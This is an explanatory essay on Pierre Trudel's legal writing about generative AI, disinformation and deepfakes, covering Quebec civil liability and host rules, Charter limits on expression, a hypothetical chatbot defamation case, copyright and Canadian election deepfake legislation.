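# Pierre Trudel's Le Devoir columns on generative AI, disinformation and deepfakes

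## Pierre Trudel and the legal ideas behind his columns

Pierre Trudel is a professor of media and information law at the Université de Montréal and a regular columnist for *Le Devoir*, a French-language daily in Montreal. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, his subjects have included generative AI (software trained on large collections of existing works to produce text, images, sound or video on request), disinformation (false statements spread to deceive) and deepfakes (realistic synthetic images or recordings of people doing or saying things they never did or said). His arguments on all three draw on Quebec's civil law, Canada's constitution and positions he has developed over some thirty years of academic writing.

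Trudel is based at the Centre de recherche en droit public, the university's public law research centre, which dates back to 1962 according to its annual report, CRDP (2024). He directed the centre from 1990 to 1995 and was the first holder of the university's L.R. Wilson Chair on information technology law and electronic commerce, from 2003 to 2015, according to CAN-TECH Law's biographical note *Pierre Trudel*. The Royal Society of Canada elected him in 2017, and its *M. Pierre Trudel* calls him a pioneer in the law on how information is produced and circulated.

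He has also advised governments. He was research director of a federal task force on broadcasting in the 1980s. In 2018 Ottawa named him to a panel reviewing the broadcasting and telecommunications laws, and in 2022 he co-chaired an expert group on harmful online content, as he notes in *Les limites à l'expression de propos controversés*, an April 2023 lecture. The 2018 panel recommended legislation on the liability of digital providers for harmful content, according to *La lutte contre les contenus haineux sur les plateformes de médias sociaux*, a comparative study of online hate regulation. Trudel's writing on how Ottawa should regulate platforms is therefore partly about advice he helped to give.

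### Civil liability: fault, harm and causation

Private law in Quebec rests on a Civil Code, and article 1457 sets out its general rule on harm to others. Everyone must follow the rules of conduct that circumstances, usage or the law impose, so as not to injure other people. Anyone who fails in this duty commits a fault and must repair any bodily, moral or material injury it causes. This duty to repair is called civil liability. A claimant must prove a fault, a harm, and a causal link between the two.

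The rule is very general. In *La responsabilité sur internet en droit civil québécois*, Trudel (2008) told a seminar of judges that it applies to neurologists and window cleaners alike. It also applies to anyone who posts something online. The Code does not list faults, so a judge asks how far the defendant's conduct fell short of that of a prudent and diligent person in the same situation.

A false statement is therefore not automatically a fault. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a contractor paid a bribe. The contractor must show that a careful journalist would not have run the story on the evidence available, that the contractor's reputation or business suffered, and that the story was the cause. In the April 2023 lecture, Trudel points out that the more broadly courts define fault in such cases, the more they restrict expression. He objects to judges who measure fault against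 a single school of journalistic ethics, because that effectively turns the school's views into law.

Whoever wrote harmful words online may be anonymous or out of reach, so the victim seeks to hold those who carried them liable. In 2008 Trudel tied this liability to control, so that a company with more freedom to decide what it publishes bears more responsibility for it. He cites a 2005 Quebec case, *Vaillancourt v. Lagacé*, in which people sought an injunction over comments on a blog. The judge found that they had not established an apparent right, because nothing showed that the defendants controlled the comments or had the technical means to delete them. An editor chooses what to publish and to whom, and has no obligation to publish anything. By that reasoning, an internet access provider that read every message and forwarded only those it approved of would also be acting as an editor.

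### When a host becomes liable

Quebec has special rules for intermediaries in its Act to establish a legal framework for information technology (2001), or IT framework act. Section 22 covers hosts, services such as social networks that store what their users post and make it available. A host is not initially liable for what users do with the material they store there. It may become liable if it knows that the material serves an illicit activity, or knows of circumstances that make this apparent, and does not act promptly to block access or otherwise stop the activity. Under section 27, a host has no duty to monitor content or look for wrongdoing. Trudel compares a host to a hotel, which is neither required nor allowed to supervise what guests do in their rooms, but is liable for the damage if it knowingly becomes a centre of illegal activity.

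The word "illicit" in section 22 is wider than "illegal" and covers acts that no statute forbids but that could amount to a fault under the Civil Code, such as revealing a private fact about someone. A host that loses its protection may be liable, but not automatically, because the judge still applies the ordinary test of the prudent and diligent person. The protection also depends on what a company does with a particular document, whatever it calls itself, so a blogger is the publisher of her own posts and the host of her readers' comments. It is a little perverse that a host that chooses to monitor its service exposes itself to liability through the knowledge it acquires.

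When a deepfake puts a private citizen in a compromising scene, the person who posts it is the first to answer for it. The social network is liable only if it learns what the video is and then does too little, by which time thousands of people may have copied it. American law protects the network further. In his 2019 slides *Les médias sociaux et les processus de décision*, Trudel noted that American courts read section 230 of the Communications Act as giving online services near-complete immunity for third-party content. Quebec took a middle course, close to that of the European Union's 2000 directive on electronic commerce.

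Trudel no longer thinks this middle course fits the conditions it governs. In a June 2024 lecture in *La culture numérique*, Trudel (2024) said that today's online economy is very different from the one on which the legislature based section 22. He listed newer risks, including viral circulation, a much greater capacity to make deepfakes, and opaque AI systems whose decisions replace human ones.

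### Only law can limit expression, and the limit needs a justification

A law against deepfakes or disinformation must also comply with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects freedom of expression in section 2(b). Section 1 allows only reasonable limits that are set by law and that the state can justify in a free and democratic society. Trudel built his April 2023 lecture on this requirement. He argues that codes of ethics, "good practices" and the sensibilities of an audience cannot by themselves bind a speaker. He admits that such norms enter the law anyway, through elastic notions like the "reasonable person" and the "public interest", and wants judges to interpret these notions with pluralism in mind.

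He relies on *Irwin Toy*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision, for the test of justification. The court first asks whether the law meets a real and pressing need. It then asks whether the law's mechanisms are rationally connected to the problem, whether the measure is among those that restrict expression least, and whether its good effects outweigh its bad ones.

Judges are more demanding when a law limits political speech than when it limits commercial speech, because political speech is at the core of what freedom of expression protects. Trudel's example is a 1998 case about a ban on publishing opinion polls. Justice Bastarache, for the majority, treated polls as an important part of political speech and thought the court should not defer to the legislature. Justice Gonthier, dissenting, emphasised the distorting effects of polls and was willing to defer. Any ban on false election content would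 presumably provoke the same disagreement, and the majority's approach would make the ban hard to defend.

Offence is not enough of a reason either. In *Ward* (2021), a case about a comedian's jokes, the Supreme Court held five to four that a right not to be offended has no place in a democratic society. The majority considered whether the jokes were discriminatory and treated their taste as irrelevant.

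Trudel also argues in the lecture that an assertion counts as true by the standards of a particular system of validation, and that several such systems coexist and compete in a pluralist society. Even so, in *Protéger l'activité expressive et la liberté d'attention*, a lecture on "freedom of attention" that autumn, he accepted that a ban on falsehoods could be a reasonable limit if there were convincing proof of the danger and the prohibition were proportionate to it. The law would also have to distinguish fabrications meant to deceive from humorous or playful ones.

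### Editorial responsibility and the management of risk

The legal rules described so far apply to individual statements and depend on who published them and who knew about them. In his autumn 2023 lecture, Trudel argues that this addresses only part of the problem on platforms. He starts with the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who predicted in 1995 that the internet would make speech cheap. Trudel says that once anyone with a phone can reach the public, listeners' attention becomes the scarce resource, and people who want to mislead will try to capture or flood it. He concludes that protecting expression means protecting listeners from manipulation as well as speakers from censorship. He finds older support for this in rules on misleading advertising and in a 1951 American appeal decision on radio broadcasts to captive passengers on public transport, which referred to a "loss of freedom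 of attention".

A newspaper or television station attracts an audience with content it selects, and sells that audience to advertisers. The same company chooses the content, earns the money and is responsible for any defamation or misleading advertising. Trudel calls this editorial responsibility and thinks it works well enough for mass media.

On a platform, users supply the content, and the company earns its money by processing data about everyone's behaviour and using algorithms to sell targeted attention. Editorial responsibility is hard to apply to the company because it does not choose each post the way an editor does. Trudel proposes that the company that profits from the data should have a legal duty to manage how it processes them, and to identify and manage the risks of capturing people's attention or otherwise interfering with it. This duty would apply to the operation of the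 system, whereas ordinary liability applies to an item of content.

Trudel has moved the basis of responsibility from control to profit, though he had considered profit before. In 2008 he remarked that intermediaries benefit from carrying messages and that it was plausible to make them bear the risks. He also conceded that user-generated content, posted in a format that the site's owner designs, was already blurring the line between publisher and intermediary. By 2019 he was describing platforms as the public squares of the age, which capture the value of data and content produced by others. He observed that platforms have little financial incentive to remove material that draws attention. He asked whether crude prohibitions were an adequate response to such risks, citing the death of a girl in Granby, Quebec, after which people circulated images despite publication bans. In a later book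 chapter he treats a whole population's data as a collective resource, which CRDP's *Publication « Big data »* (2025) presents as a reason for legislatures to step in.

Trudel wants public bodies to enforce the duty, with the expertise and the power to demand information about how algorithms work. Unlawful messages would still be regulated. Since the middle of the last century, states have not let products as complex as medicines onto the market until experts have examined their safety and effectiveness, and he thinks connected environments deserve similar treatment. The comparison is appealing, but I would not rely on it heavily.

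A drug trial can count recoveries and side effects, but there is no agreed measure of how much manipulation of attention is too much. Emily Laidlaw argues in *The Diligent Platform and 'Lawful but Awful' Expression* that the broader analogy to product safety also has limits, because rules about discourse affect fundamental rights.

### The danger of removing lawful speech

The main objection to such duties is that they push companies to delete lawful speech, because a company that risks a penalty for leaving something up and little for removing it will remove it. Trudel wrote in 2008 that intermediaries may refuse every message that looks risky if they are too easily liable, but have no incentive to stop illicit activity on their systems if they are never liable.

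At the time, Trudel read "knowledge" in section 22 strictly. A complaint alone does not give a host knowledge that content is illicit. Otherwise, he argues, anyone who disliked a document could have it censored just by complaining. If the content is obviously illicit, the host must act as soon as it learns of it. If there is doubt, the host should obtain confirmation from an independent third party, such as a neutral expert or outside lawyer, and has no obligation to remove anything until then. A host that gives in to a baseless complaint without taking minimal precautions may commit a fault against the person whose material it deleted.

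He found partial models abroad. American copyright law lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice, after which the host must restore it unless the complainant goes to court. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2004 that a host is not liable for leaving up material that a third party has reported, unless the material is manifestly unlawful or a judge has ordered its removal.

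This reading of the statute is careful and protects speech, but it seems hard to apply at scale, since a large social network could hardly commission a legal opinion on every doubtful complaint. The threat of a lawsuit for wrongful removal also does not seem to have restrained the platforms much. By autumn 2023, Trudel himself was describing companies that had a power of life and death over expression and were free to delete accounts as their interests dictated.

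The 2008 answer also concerns single documents. A company that must reduce risk across its whole system can adjust its filters and rankings until lawful posts disappear from view, without receiving a complaint. Trudel later proposes transparent public oversight. A regulator could check whether a platform suppresses lawful speech as well as whether it spreads harm. Trudel's worry about arbitrary deletion suggests that he would want this, but he does not say so explicitly.

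One defence of Trudel's approach is that rigid removal rules may be worse. Andrey recounts that critics faulted Germany's platform law, the NetzDG, for vague instructions that let platforms over-comply without enough oversight. Canadian policymakers drew on that experience when they moved from a 24-hour removal rule towards a duty to act responsibly, the model behind later federal online safety proposals.

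Much then depends on whether the duty extends to lawful content. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, expects a law requiring the removal of "awful but lawful" material to face an immediate Charter challenge. Laidlaw also rejects any obligation to remove it, and warns that people have abused moderation systems to target marginalised groups. Yet a duty confined to illegal content would miss serious harm. Laidlaw cites the case of Molly Russell, a British girl who took her own life. A coroner's inquiry found in 2022 that the recommendation systems of Pinterest and Instagram had promoted material about self-harm, suicide and depression. Platforms can change what they recommend without deleting anything, so a duty like Trudel's looks most defensible when applied to recommendations. Trudel acknowledges, though, that persuasion often involves diverting attention, and he leaves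 open how the law should distinguish legitimate ways of doing so from illicit ones.

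## From late 2022: false answers, liability, copyright and journalism

Quebec's rules on hosts assume that a person writes the harmful words and a company stores them, but a chatbot writes the words itself. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a language model, software that has learned from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow others. It composes a new answer each time, and a well-written answer can contain a quotation, court ruling or criminal record that never existed.

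Trudel discussed AI in two texts from this period, neither of them a newspaper column. In *LCCJTI+* (2023), Gautrais, Trudel and Vermeys advised Quebec's justice ministry on how to update the IT framework act, whose French initials give the study its title. The ministry commissioned the study in March 2023, and they finished it that November, stating that the opinions were theirs alone. Trudel reused whole passages of it in his June 2024 lecture on digital culture, so his view of the risks had evidently not changed.

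### Answers that nobody can trace

Both texts complain that AI is opaque, and that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, makes it more so. This is a practical problem for reporters. The freelance journalist Hébert-Bernier wrote *ChatGPT as seen by Francis Hébert-Bernier* for Copibec, a Quebec society that licenses copying on behalf of authors and publishers. In it, Hébert-Bernier says the technology's main shortcoming is that nobody can go back and confirm how it produced a piece of information, and doubts that AI will revolutionise the profession.

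Thierry Watine, a professor at Université Laval, is much keener. In ULaval nouvelles' *Intelligence artificielle et journalisme* (2024), he complains that critics keep faulting the machine for being imperfect when humans are imperfect too. He says people judge ChatGPT after one or two tries, when they should argue with it, tell it they are dissatisfied and push it further. He thinks this trains journalists to ask good questions, which is the basis of their job.

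A second answer from the same model does not confirm the first, however good the question was, though Watine is surely right that a vague question gets a vague answer. Many chatbots now search the web and link to pages, which the reporter can at least open and read. World Press Freedom Canada (2025) reports that a speaker at a November 2025 event advised journalists to treat AI like an intern who needs training, guidance and plenty of fact-checking. The comparison is also useful legally, since an editor who prints an intern's unchecked claim cannot shift responsibility to the intern.

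Quebec's courts have taken a similar position with people who appear before them. The Superior Court issued a notice on AI in 2023 and the Court of Québec followed in 2024; Barreau de Montréal (2024) lists both among its training materials for lawyers. In October 2025 the Superior Court ordered Jean Laprade, who was representing himself, to pay $5,000 for filing citations that an AI tool had invented. Civil liability is harder to establish than this kind of misconduct in a lawsuit, which a judge can sanction without asking whether anyone suffered a loss.

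### A false conviction, step by step

The following example is invented and does not come from Trudel's columns. A reporter asks a chatbot about Anne Roy, who runs a daycare in Sherbrooke. The chatbot replies that a court convicted her of fraud in 2016, although she has no criminal record. The newspaper prints the claim, and parents withdraw their children.

Her claim against the newspaper is straightforward. Criminal convictions are public record, so a careful journalist would have looked for the judgment, found nothing and dropped the story. The reporter's failure to look is the fault, and the article caused the harm, which is her loss of clients. The newspaper is liable for the reporter's fault because the Civil Code makes employers responsible for faults that employees commit in the course of their work.

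If a neighbour rather than the reporter had asked the chatbot the question and told nobody the answer, Roy would have no claim against him. If the neighbour had posted the answer on Facebook as fact, he would be in roughly the newspaper's position, although a judge would compare him with a prudent private citizen rather than a professional.

Roy would find it harder to hold the maker liable, because a wrong answer is not a fault in itself. She would have to show that a prudent company would have done more. She could argue that the company knew its system sometimes invents criminal records, and that it could have made the system check a source or decline to answer when someone asks about a private person's past. Her case would be stronger if she had reported the error and the company had not corrected it.

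The company would reply that no developer can eliminate such errors and that it warns every user to verify answers. The warning would give it limited protection, because the Civil Code does not allow anyone to exclude liability for moral injury, which includes damage to reputation, and a notice cannot remove a duty owed to third parties. Lavery, a Quebec law firm, observes that chatbot owners generally disclaim responsibility for how their tools treat personal information, but Roy never agreed to those terms. A judge could still count the warning among the company's precautions.

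The company's better argument is that a newspaper's failure to do its job caused Roy to lose her clients. A judge might accept this, or might find both at fault, since a company can foresee that some users will believe its chatbot. If both were at fault, the Code lets Roy collect the full amount from either one, and the two then divide it according to the seriousness of their faults. If she lost $50,000 and the judge put four-fifths of the blame on the newspaper, the newspaper could pay her everything and recover $10,000 from the company.

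Roy might also rely on the rule that whoever has custody of a thing is liable for injury the thing causes by acting autonomously, unless the custodian proves that it committed no fault. She would then not have to prove what went wrong inside a system she cannot inspect. It is debatable whether a language model is a "thing" in this sense, and whether its maker still has custody once a customer is using it.

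### Why the host rule fits badly

The host rule in section 22 covers documents that users store, so its protection does not seem to extend to answers that a chatbot generates. Roy's user only asked a question, and the company's own system wrote the false sentence. On Trudel's document-by-document reading of the act, a chatbot company could be the host of a file that a customer uploads and shares, but directly responsible for the answers it generates.

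The one serious counterargument is that section 22 also covers services that refer people to documents, such as search tools. If a website had already published the false conviction and the chatbot quoted it accurately with a link, the company could plausibly say that it had only pointed to someone else's statement. This argument fails if the website was correct and the model confused two women with the same name, because the model would then have created the falsehood.

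Decisions elsewhere have differed on whether companies are liable for their chatbots' false answers. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website. In May 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings and partly on the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

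Roy's reporter did believe it, and Quebec law protects speakers less than American law does, so the Georgia ruling is weak support for a company sued in Montreal. A false answer can also harm someone without being published in a newspaper. In December 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after an AI summary on Google wrongly described him as a sex offender.

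### What the 2023 study recommends for intermediaries

Gautrais and colleagues start from control, the act's existing basis for liability, and note that many platforms now have powerful control over their users. Under the same principle, those platforms therefore bear heavier responsibility. Trudel emphasized control early on and profit later, but here, in 2023, he was still prepared to use both.

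The authors also object to how risk currently falls on users. A Facebook member is supposed to understand the consequences of consenting, adjust the settings and keep track of the data, despite usually being the weaker party. The authors think the law should correct such imbalances.

The study maintains that intermediaries are not publishers but are well placed to know the risks and reduce them. It makes six proposals on liability. The law should apply consistently online and offline. Regulators for different sectors should work as a network. The law should protect freedom of attention, the subject of the lecture Trudel (2023) gave that autumn. Companies should owe duties of diligence, be required to assess and manage risks, and be accountable for their algorithms.

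A duty to assess risks would change Roy's position considerably. Today she must work out, as an outsider, what a prudent developer would have done. Under such a duty, the developer would have to test beforehand how often its system invents criminal records for real people, and show what it did about the results. If the developer had not tested, Roy would have evidence of fault.

Companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse to answer. A chatbot that declines every question about criminal records will never defame Roy, but it will also withhold the true conviction of a mayor or a financial adviser, which the public has good reason to know about. This is the problem of over-removal again, but it is harder to detect because no one can count the answers a chatbot did not give. A sensible duty would also have to penalise needless refusals, or at least make companies report them.

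### Bill C-27 and the case for using Quebec's own law

The federal government tried to regulate the technology through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, which it introduced in June 2022. The act would have required companies to identify and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but left that term to be defined in later regulations. The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

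Gautrais and colleagues called the AI legislation nebulous, despite Trudel's support for risk management. They pointed out that the government had added the AI part to a privacy reform that had already dragged on for years, and that many provisions would remain imprecise until regulations filled them in. Meanwhile, the responsible minister was promoting a voluntary code of conduct.

The study's criticism of vagueness is fair but awkward, because the study also calls for rules that can respond quickly as technology changes, and regulations are the ordinary way to do that. Quebec's act has allowed the government to adopt decrees and regulations since 2001, and the study concedes that very little came of it in twenty years. A company can live with delegated rules if the statute makes their purpose clear, but the federal bill left open even which systems it covered.

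Trudel's June 2024 lecture suggests a deeper objection, though he did not direct it at the bill. He argues for treating a population's data as a collective resource. When a streaming service uses everyone's listening habits to build its playlists, the community's interest in how it does so is generally greater than any one listener's. Drawing on an author named Bellanger, he adds that personal data cannot really be separated, because anyone who gives an app access to a contact list or calendar also gives away information about other people. Laws built on individual consent therefore leave the profitable processing without meaningful supervision, and he mocks the remedies they offer, such as changing one's settings or making a show of quitting Instagram.

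The federal bill was open to this criticism. *ChatGPT's Infrastructural Ambitions*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, faulted it for concentrating on economic or psychological harm to individuals. The paper proposed treating the information behind language models as a commons, because ChatGPT could not exist without material that people produced collectively. Individual harm still needs a remedy, however, because a collective right over mass data would not compensate Roy for the clients she lost.

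For Quebec, the study mainly suggests extending the IT framework act, which regulates transferring, retaining, consulting and communicating documents. Gautrais and colleagues propose adding a fifth operation, "processing", because AI does something these four don't cover, which they describe as making data talk. They prefer laws that do not name a technology, because such laws tend to age better. Their best example is the act's rules on biometrics, which refer to documents that present a "personal characteristic" and could therefore apply to the smart cameras that some companies want to install in pharmacies against shoplifting. They would still allow special rules for self-driving cars and for AI in schools.

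*Les grandes oubliées de l'intelligence artificielle*, by the law firm Lavery, has a similar starting point, reminding readers that AI is also an information technology. Law professors Castets-Renard and Hulin take the opposite side in the magazine *Policy Options* and conclude that it is time for legislation specific to AI.

The pharmacy example shows that general wording can still apply to new technology, but it works because the drafters in 2001 already had biometrics in mind. They did not anticipate a machine that writes, and the host rule shows the resulting gap. Adding "processing" to the list would fill part of that gap, but the word covers spam filters as well as chatbots, so someone would still have to write specific duties for each.

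The study would give much of that work to the act's harmonisation committee, which could draw up guides and models and bring together the human rights commission, the privacy regulator and the consumer protection office. Trudel's lecture argues more generally that life online crosses the boundaries between agencies, so they have to act as a network. Roy's complaint is an example, since it concerns her reputation, the accuracy of information about her and possibly the safety of a consumer product. The danger is that each agency waits for another to act. The study acknowledges that the committee's role overlaps with that of a second committee, under the law that created Quebec's digital ministry.

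Among the newer tools, they would accept regulatory sandboxes (temporary trials in which companies test a product under supervision), provided there are safeguards for admitting companies and settling disagreements. They see no need for a new whistleblower scheme, because Quebec already has several, and they doubt that the province should give legal status to "ethical" hackers, partly because criminal law is federal.

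### Training on articles

News publishers have two grievances against AI companies, and copyright law treats them very differently. One is that developers copied articles to train their models. In training, software repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to predict the words in a collection of texts. This requires copying the texts, and under Canadian law only the copyright owner has the right to reproduce a work or a substantial part of it.

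The usual defence is fair dealing, which allows copying without permission for certain listed purposes, including research. A court first asks whether the purpose is on the list and then whether the dealing was fair, considering factors such as how much the defendant copied, what alternatives it had and how the copying affects the market for the work. Developers say a model learns general patterns and does not republish the articles. Publishers answer that copying entire archives to build a commercial product is not research in any ordinary sense, and that the product competes with them.

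Whether getting permission is practical is also disputed. *Comment entraîner votre LLaMA*, from IPIC, Canada's institute of intellectual property professionals, presents the developers' difficulty: they need vast amounts of good text, and the cost and time may make it impossible to get a licence from every author. The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, which represents about 50 organisations, told parliamentarians that the Copyright Act already prohibits unauthorised use and asked for authorisation, remuneration and transparency, according to openparliament.ca.

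It is reasonable to argue that licensing millions of scattered blog posts is impossible. The argument is much weaker for newspapers, which are few, easy to find and used to selling licences. Societies like Copibec also exist so that users don't have to negotiate with every author.

Legislators were late to address copyright in AI. Langlois, in *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle et droit d'auteur*, calls intellectual property a blind spot of AI ethics, whose principles shaped both the European AI law and Bill C-27. The Canadian government consulted on copyright and generative AI from October 2023 to January 2024, and raised the possibility of an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. When it published a summary of the responses in 2025, creators and technology companies still disagreed about the exception.

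In November 2024 the owners of the *Toronto Star*, Postmedia, *The Globe and Mail*, The Canadian Press and CBC/Radio-Canada sued OpenAI in Ontario. OpenAI argued that the province's courts had no jurisdiction over it, but the Superior Court rejected that argument in November 2025. The ruling left open whether training infringes copyright.

The Montreal daily *La Presse* could not join them. Patrick Bourbeau of *La Presse* told Isarta that its website's terms require any lawsuit to take place in Quebec, so the risk of dismissal in Ontario was too great. He wants compensation for what he calls systematic plundering by a company valued at 500 billion dollars.

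Trudel's lecture concerns data about behaviour and does not mention copyright. Applied to articles, his argument would support public oversight of how companies use a training collection, if the collection's value comes from the whole. A payment that all contributors share may then also suit it better than millions of separate permissions. But unlike data about behaviour, which is a by-product of living online, a newspaper article is work that a publisher paid someone to write. Treating articles as a common resource could weaken the claim for payment that keeps reporters employed.

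### Keeping the reader

The other grievance, that chatbots draw readers away from newspapers, would remain even if every developer bought a licence for training. A reader who wants to know why a bridge is closed can now ask a chatbot, get a paragraph drawn from a newspaper's reporting and never visit the newspaper's website. The publisher loses the advertising revenue and perhaps a subscriber.

Copyright is a poor remedy here because it protects how a journalist expresses facts, not the facts themselves. An answer that reproduces several paragraphs may infringe copyright, but one that restates the reason for the closure in different words probably does not, even though the publisher loses just as many readers.

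The Online News Act, which Parliament passed in 2023 as Bill C-18, comes closer to addressing the problem. It makes dominant platforms that reproduce news or facilitate access to it bargain with news organisations, and an AI answer with links arguably facilitates access. But Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and an AI company might likewise drop Canadian newspapers and answer from worse sources.

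Trudel's idea of editorial responsibility fits these answers better than it fits social networks, where users supply the content. A company whose own system answers questions about the news produces the text, holds the reader's attention and earns the money, much as a newspaper does. By that reasoning, it should accept the same liability for errors as a newspaper, which would also give it a reason to pay for reliable reporting.

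## From 2024: election disinformation, deepfakes and the laws proposed against them

People who post a deepfake of a candidate or make up a story about an election mean to deceive, whereas a chatbot that invents a criminal conviction does so by accident. Between 2024 and 2026, Canadian legislators proposed at least seven laws that address such deliberate deception or the services that spread it.

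Trudel explained his reasoning on false speech in two lectures in 2023, before the first of these bills. The lectures suggest what he would ask of such a law, but not what he thinks of any particular bill. He also commented on parts of *AI and Democracy* (Boine, 2024), a plain-language report on elections written for two Montreal AI organisations, IVADO and CEIMIA. Those organisations take sole responsibility for the text, so its conclusions are not evidence of his views.

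### Who can sue over a lie

A deepfake of a named person has an obvious victim. Under article 36 of Quebec's Civil Code, it can be an invasion of privacy to use someone's name, image, likeness or voice for any purpose other than legitimately informing the public. The Supreme Court enforced a similar right in *Aubry* (1998), when it upheld damages of $2,000 for a teenager after an arts magazine printed, without her consent, a genuine and harmless photograph of her sitting on some steps in Montreal. Politicians have less control over genuine pictures of themselves because the public has an interest in what they do, but a fabricated scene doesn't inform the public.

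An invented report that Ottawa is about to tax the sale of family homes may change votes if thousands of people share it, but nobody can sue over it because it doesn't violate anyone's image, privacy or reputation. Members of a smeared group may not have a claim either. In *Bou Malhab* (2011), the Supreme Court dismissed a class action over a radio host's insults to Arab and Haitian taxi drivers in Montreal, because the drivers had not shown that each of them suffered a personal injury.

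The remaining option is for the state to prohibit the falsehood itself. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down, by four votes to three, an old criminal offence of spreading false news. Prosecutors had used it against Ernst Zündel, who published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The majority thought the offence was so broad that it could deter much legitimate speech. In 2021 an Ontario judge struck down a ban on certain false statements about candidates because Parliament had dropped the requirement that the speaker know the statement is false. Parliament then restored the requirement. A narrow ban on deliberate lies may therefore survive a court challenge, even though a general one would not.

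Federal regulations hold broadcasters to a stricter rule, forbidding licensed radio and television stations to air false or misleading news. In his April 2023 lecture, Trudel cited broadcasting law, which requires quality and balance, as an example of a limit on expression. Such limits are workable because a station is a known company that chose the item and, unlike someone with an anonymous account, has a licence it could lose.

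Parliament chose a narrow ban in Bill C-25, which received royal assent in June 2026 and prohibits sophisticated deepfakes of people involved in an election if the maker intends to mislead. Whether the ban was needed was debatable. The old rule applied to anyone who falsely claimed to be a candidate, or that someone else was one, as BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* explains, and a person who posts a doctored video of a party leader makes no such claim. Robichaud-Durand (2023), in *L’hypertrucage*, thought that elections law already seemed to cover political deepfakes, and that it was the victims of sexual deepfakes who lacked a concrete remedy.

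C-25 seems to meet most of the conditions that Trudel set for such a ban in his autumn 2023 lecture. Its requirement of intent should protect most parody, and its scope is limited. He also wanted convincing proof of danger, which is harder to find.

### How much danger the election evidence shows

During the 2025 federal campaign, the law professors Catherine Régis and Florian Martin-Bariteau published an open letter in *La Presse* calling AI without safeguards a serious threat to democracy. In their examples from 2024, which IVADO's *AI and Elections* (2025) repeats, people used AI to attack the computer systems of Romania's electoral institutions, to make realistic fakes of female politicians in Brazil, and to discourage Americans from voting. These are different problems, and a ban on deepfakes would not address the attacks in Romania.

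Canada's election went better than the letter might suggest. In May 2025, Obvia (2025), a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI, reported that AI content seemed to have fooled few voters, according to the first analyses. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *L'écosystème canadien de l'information durant l'élection fédérale de 2025* concludes that nobody compromised the vote's integrity or outcome. The researchers found no evidence of material covert foreign interference, but judged that the United States and China had both affected the political environment. They also found that influencers had become the loudest political voices online, ahead of journalists, politicians and parties. Laws against deepfakes do not apply to influencers who mislead people in their own voices.

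Deepfakes of politicians did become more common during the campaign, according to the full report by the Réseau canadien de recherche sur les médias numériques, a network of researchers who study online media. Some of the makers were more interested in money than in influencing the vote. Fraudsters bought Facebook advertisements that imitated a news broadcast and showed a fake Mark Carney recommending an investment.

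Jean-François Godbout, a political scientist at the Université de Montréal, thinks deepfakes have a small effect on opinion because they win over few new people and mainly reinforce those who already believe the message. He says this in Mila's *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a public meeting, where he also says a high-quality deepfake now costs ten US dollars. Quebec's science ethics commission similarly found in its 2026 opinion, *Les risques éthiques des systèmes d'IA pour la démocratie*, that political deepfakes now mostly harden the views of a minority.

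This evidence weakens the case for a broad ban on false content, but it can miss people who were fooled, because someone who believed a fake cannot tell a researcher that it fooled them. National findings also cannot rule out an effect in a single riding, and in 2025 the Liberals won Terrebonne, north of Montreal, by one vote after a recount.

Deepfakes can also harm an election without changing any voter's mind. If a woman leaves politics because strangers keep circulating sexual fakes of her, they have changed who stands for election. The Commission de l’éthique en science et en technologie puts online violence first among its nine risks, ahead of political disinformation. Sexual fakes of a politician are also easier to legislate against than most election harms, because she has rights that a court can enforce.

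The commission recommends labelling and faster removal. Labels are useful for honest users, but people who want to deceive won't apply them, so the companies that make image generators would have to mark their output automatically. Voters might then trust unmarked fakes more. Faster removal is difficult because someone must first decide what is fake.

### A fake video three days before a vote

In an invented example, Denis Caron is a candidate in a federal riding in Gatineau, where many voters work for the government. On the Friday evening before a Monday election, an anonymous account posts a video in which he assures donors that he will support moving 2,000 federal jobs out of the city. He never said it. The advance polls closed days ago, so the video can't change those votes. Caron has about sixty hours to respond before the remaining voters go to the polls.

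His quickest option is to deny it, which he can do within the hour. He can also show where he was on the day of the supposed meeting and ask reporters to check. FRQ (2026), Quebec's research funding agency, puts legal tools and court action at the end of its public guide to false information, after sheets on recognising tricks, warning people in advance and correcting facts. That order is sensible with a vote so close. But a denial also alerts people who had not seen the video, and politicians caught on genuine recordings also say the recording is fake.

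Caron can also report the video to the social network. But under Trudel's strict 2008 reading of Quebec's host rule, a complaint alone would not oblige the network to act, and the network would have to find an independent expert on a Saturday. If a candidate's word were enough, any candidate could have an authentic recording taken down until the polls closed.

The network could instead stop recommending the video and attach a notice while someone checks it. This would limit the damage from a fake without removing a real video. But the host rule does not require this, and a network is unlikely to improvise a good procedure over a weekend. It would need staff on call, a way for candidates to reach them and a standard for deciding, all in place before the campaign. This is the practical argument for a risk-management duty like the one Trudel proposes.

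A Superior Court judge can hear an urgent request for a provisional injunction, which lasts up to ten days. Caron must show an apparent right, serious harm and urgency. He must also show that refusing the order would hurt him more than granting it would hurt the other side. Quebec judges are reluctant to restrain speech before a trial. In 2010 the Court of Appeal overturned an order shutting down an online forum where residents of Rawdon criticised their mayor. Caron's case is stronger, because a fabricated video is not an opinion. But he doesn't know who posted it, so he would have to seek an order against the network, whose lawyers may be in California. If everything went well, he might have the order on Sunday, and by then other people would have posted copies.

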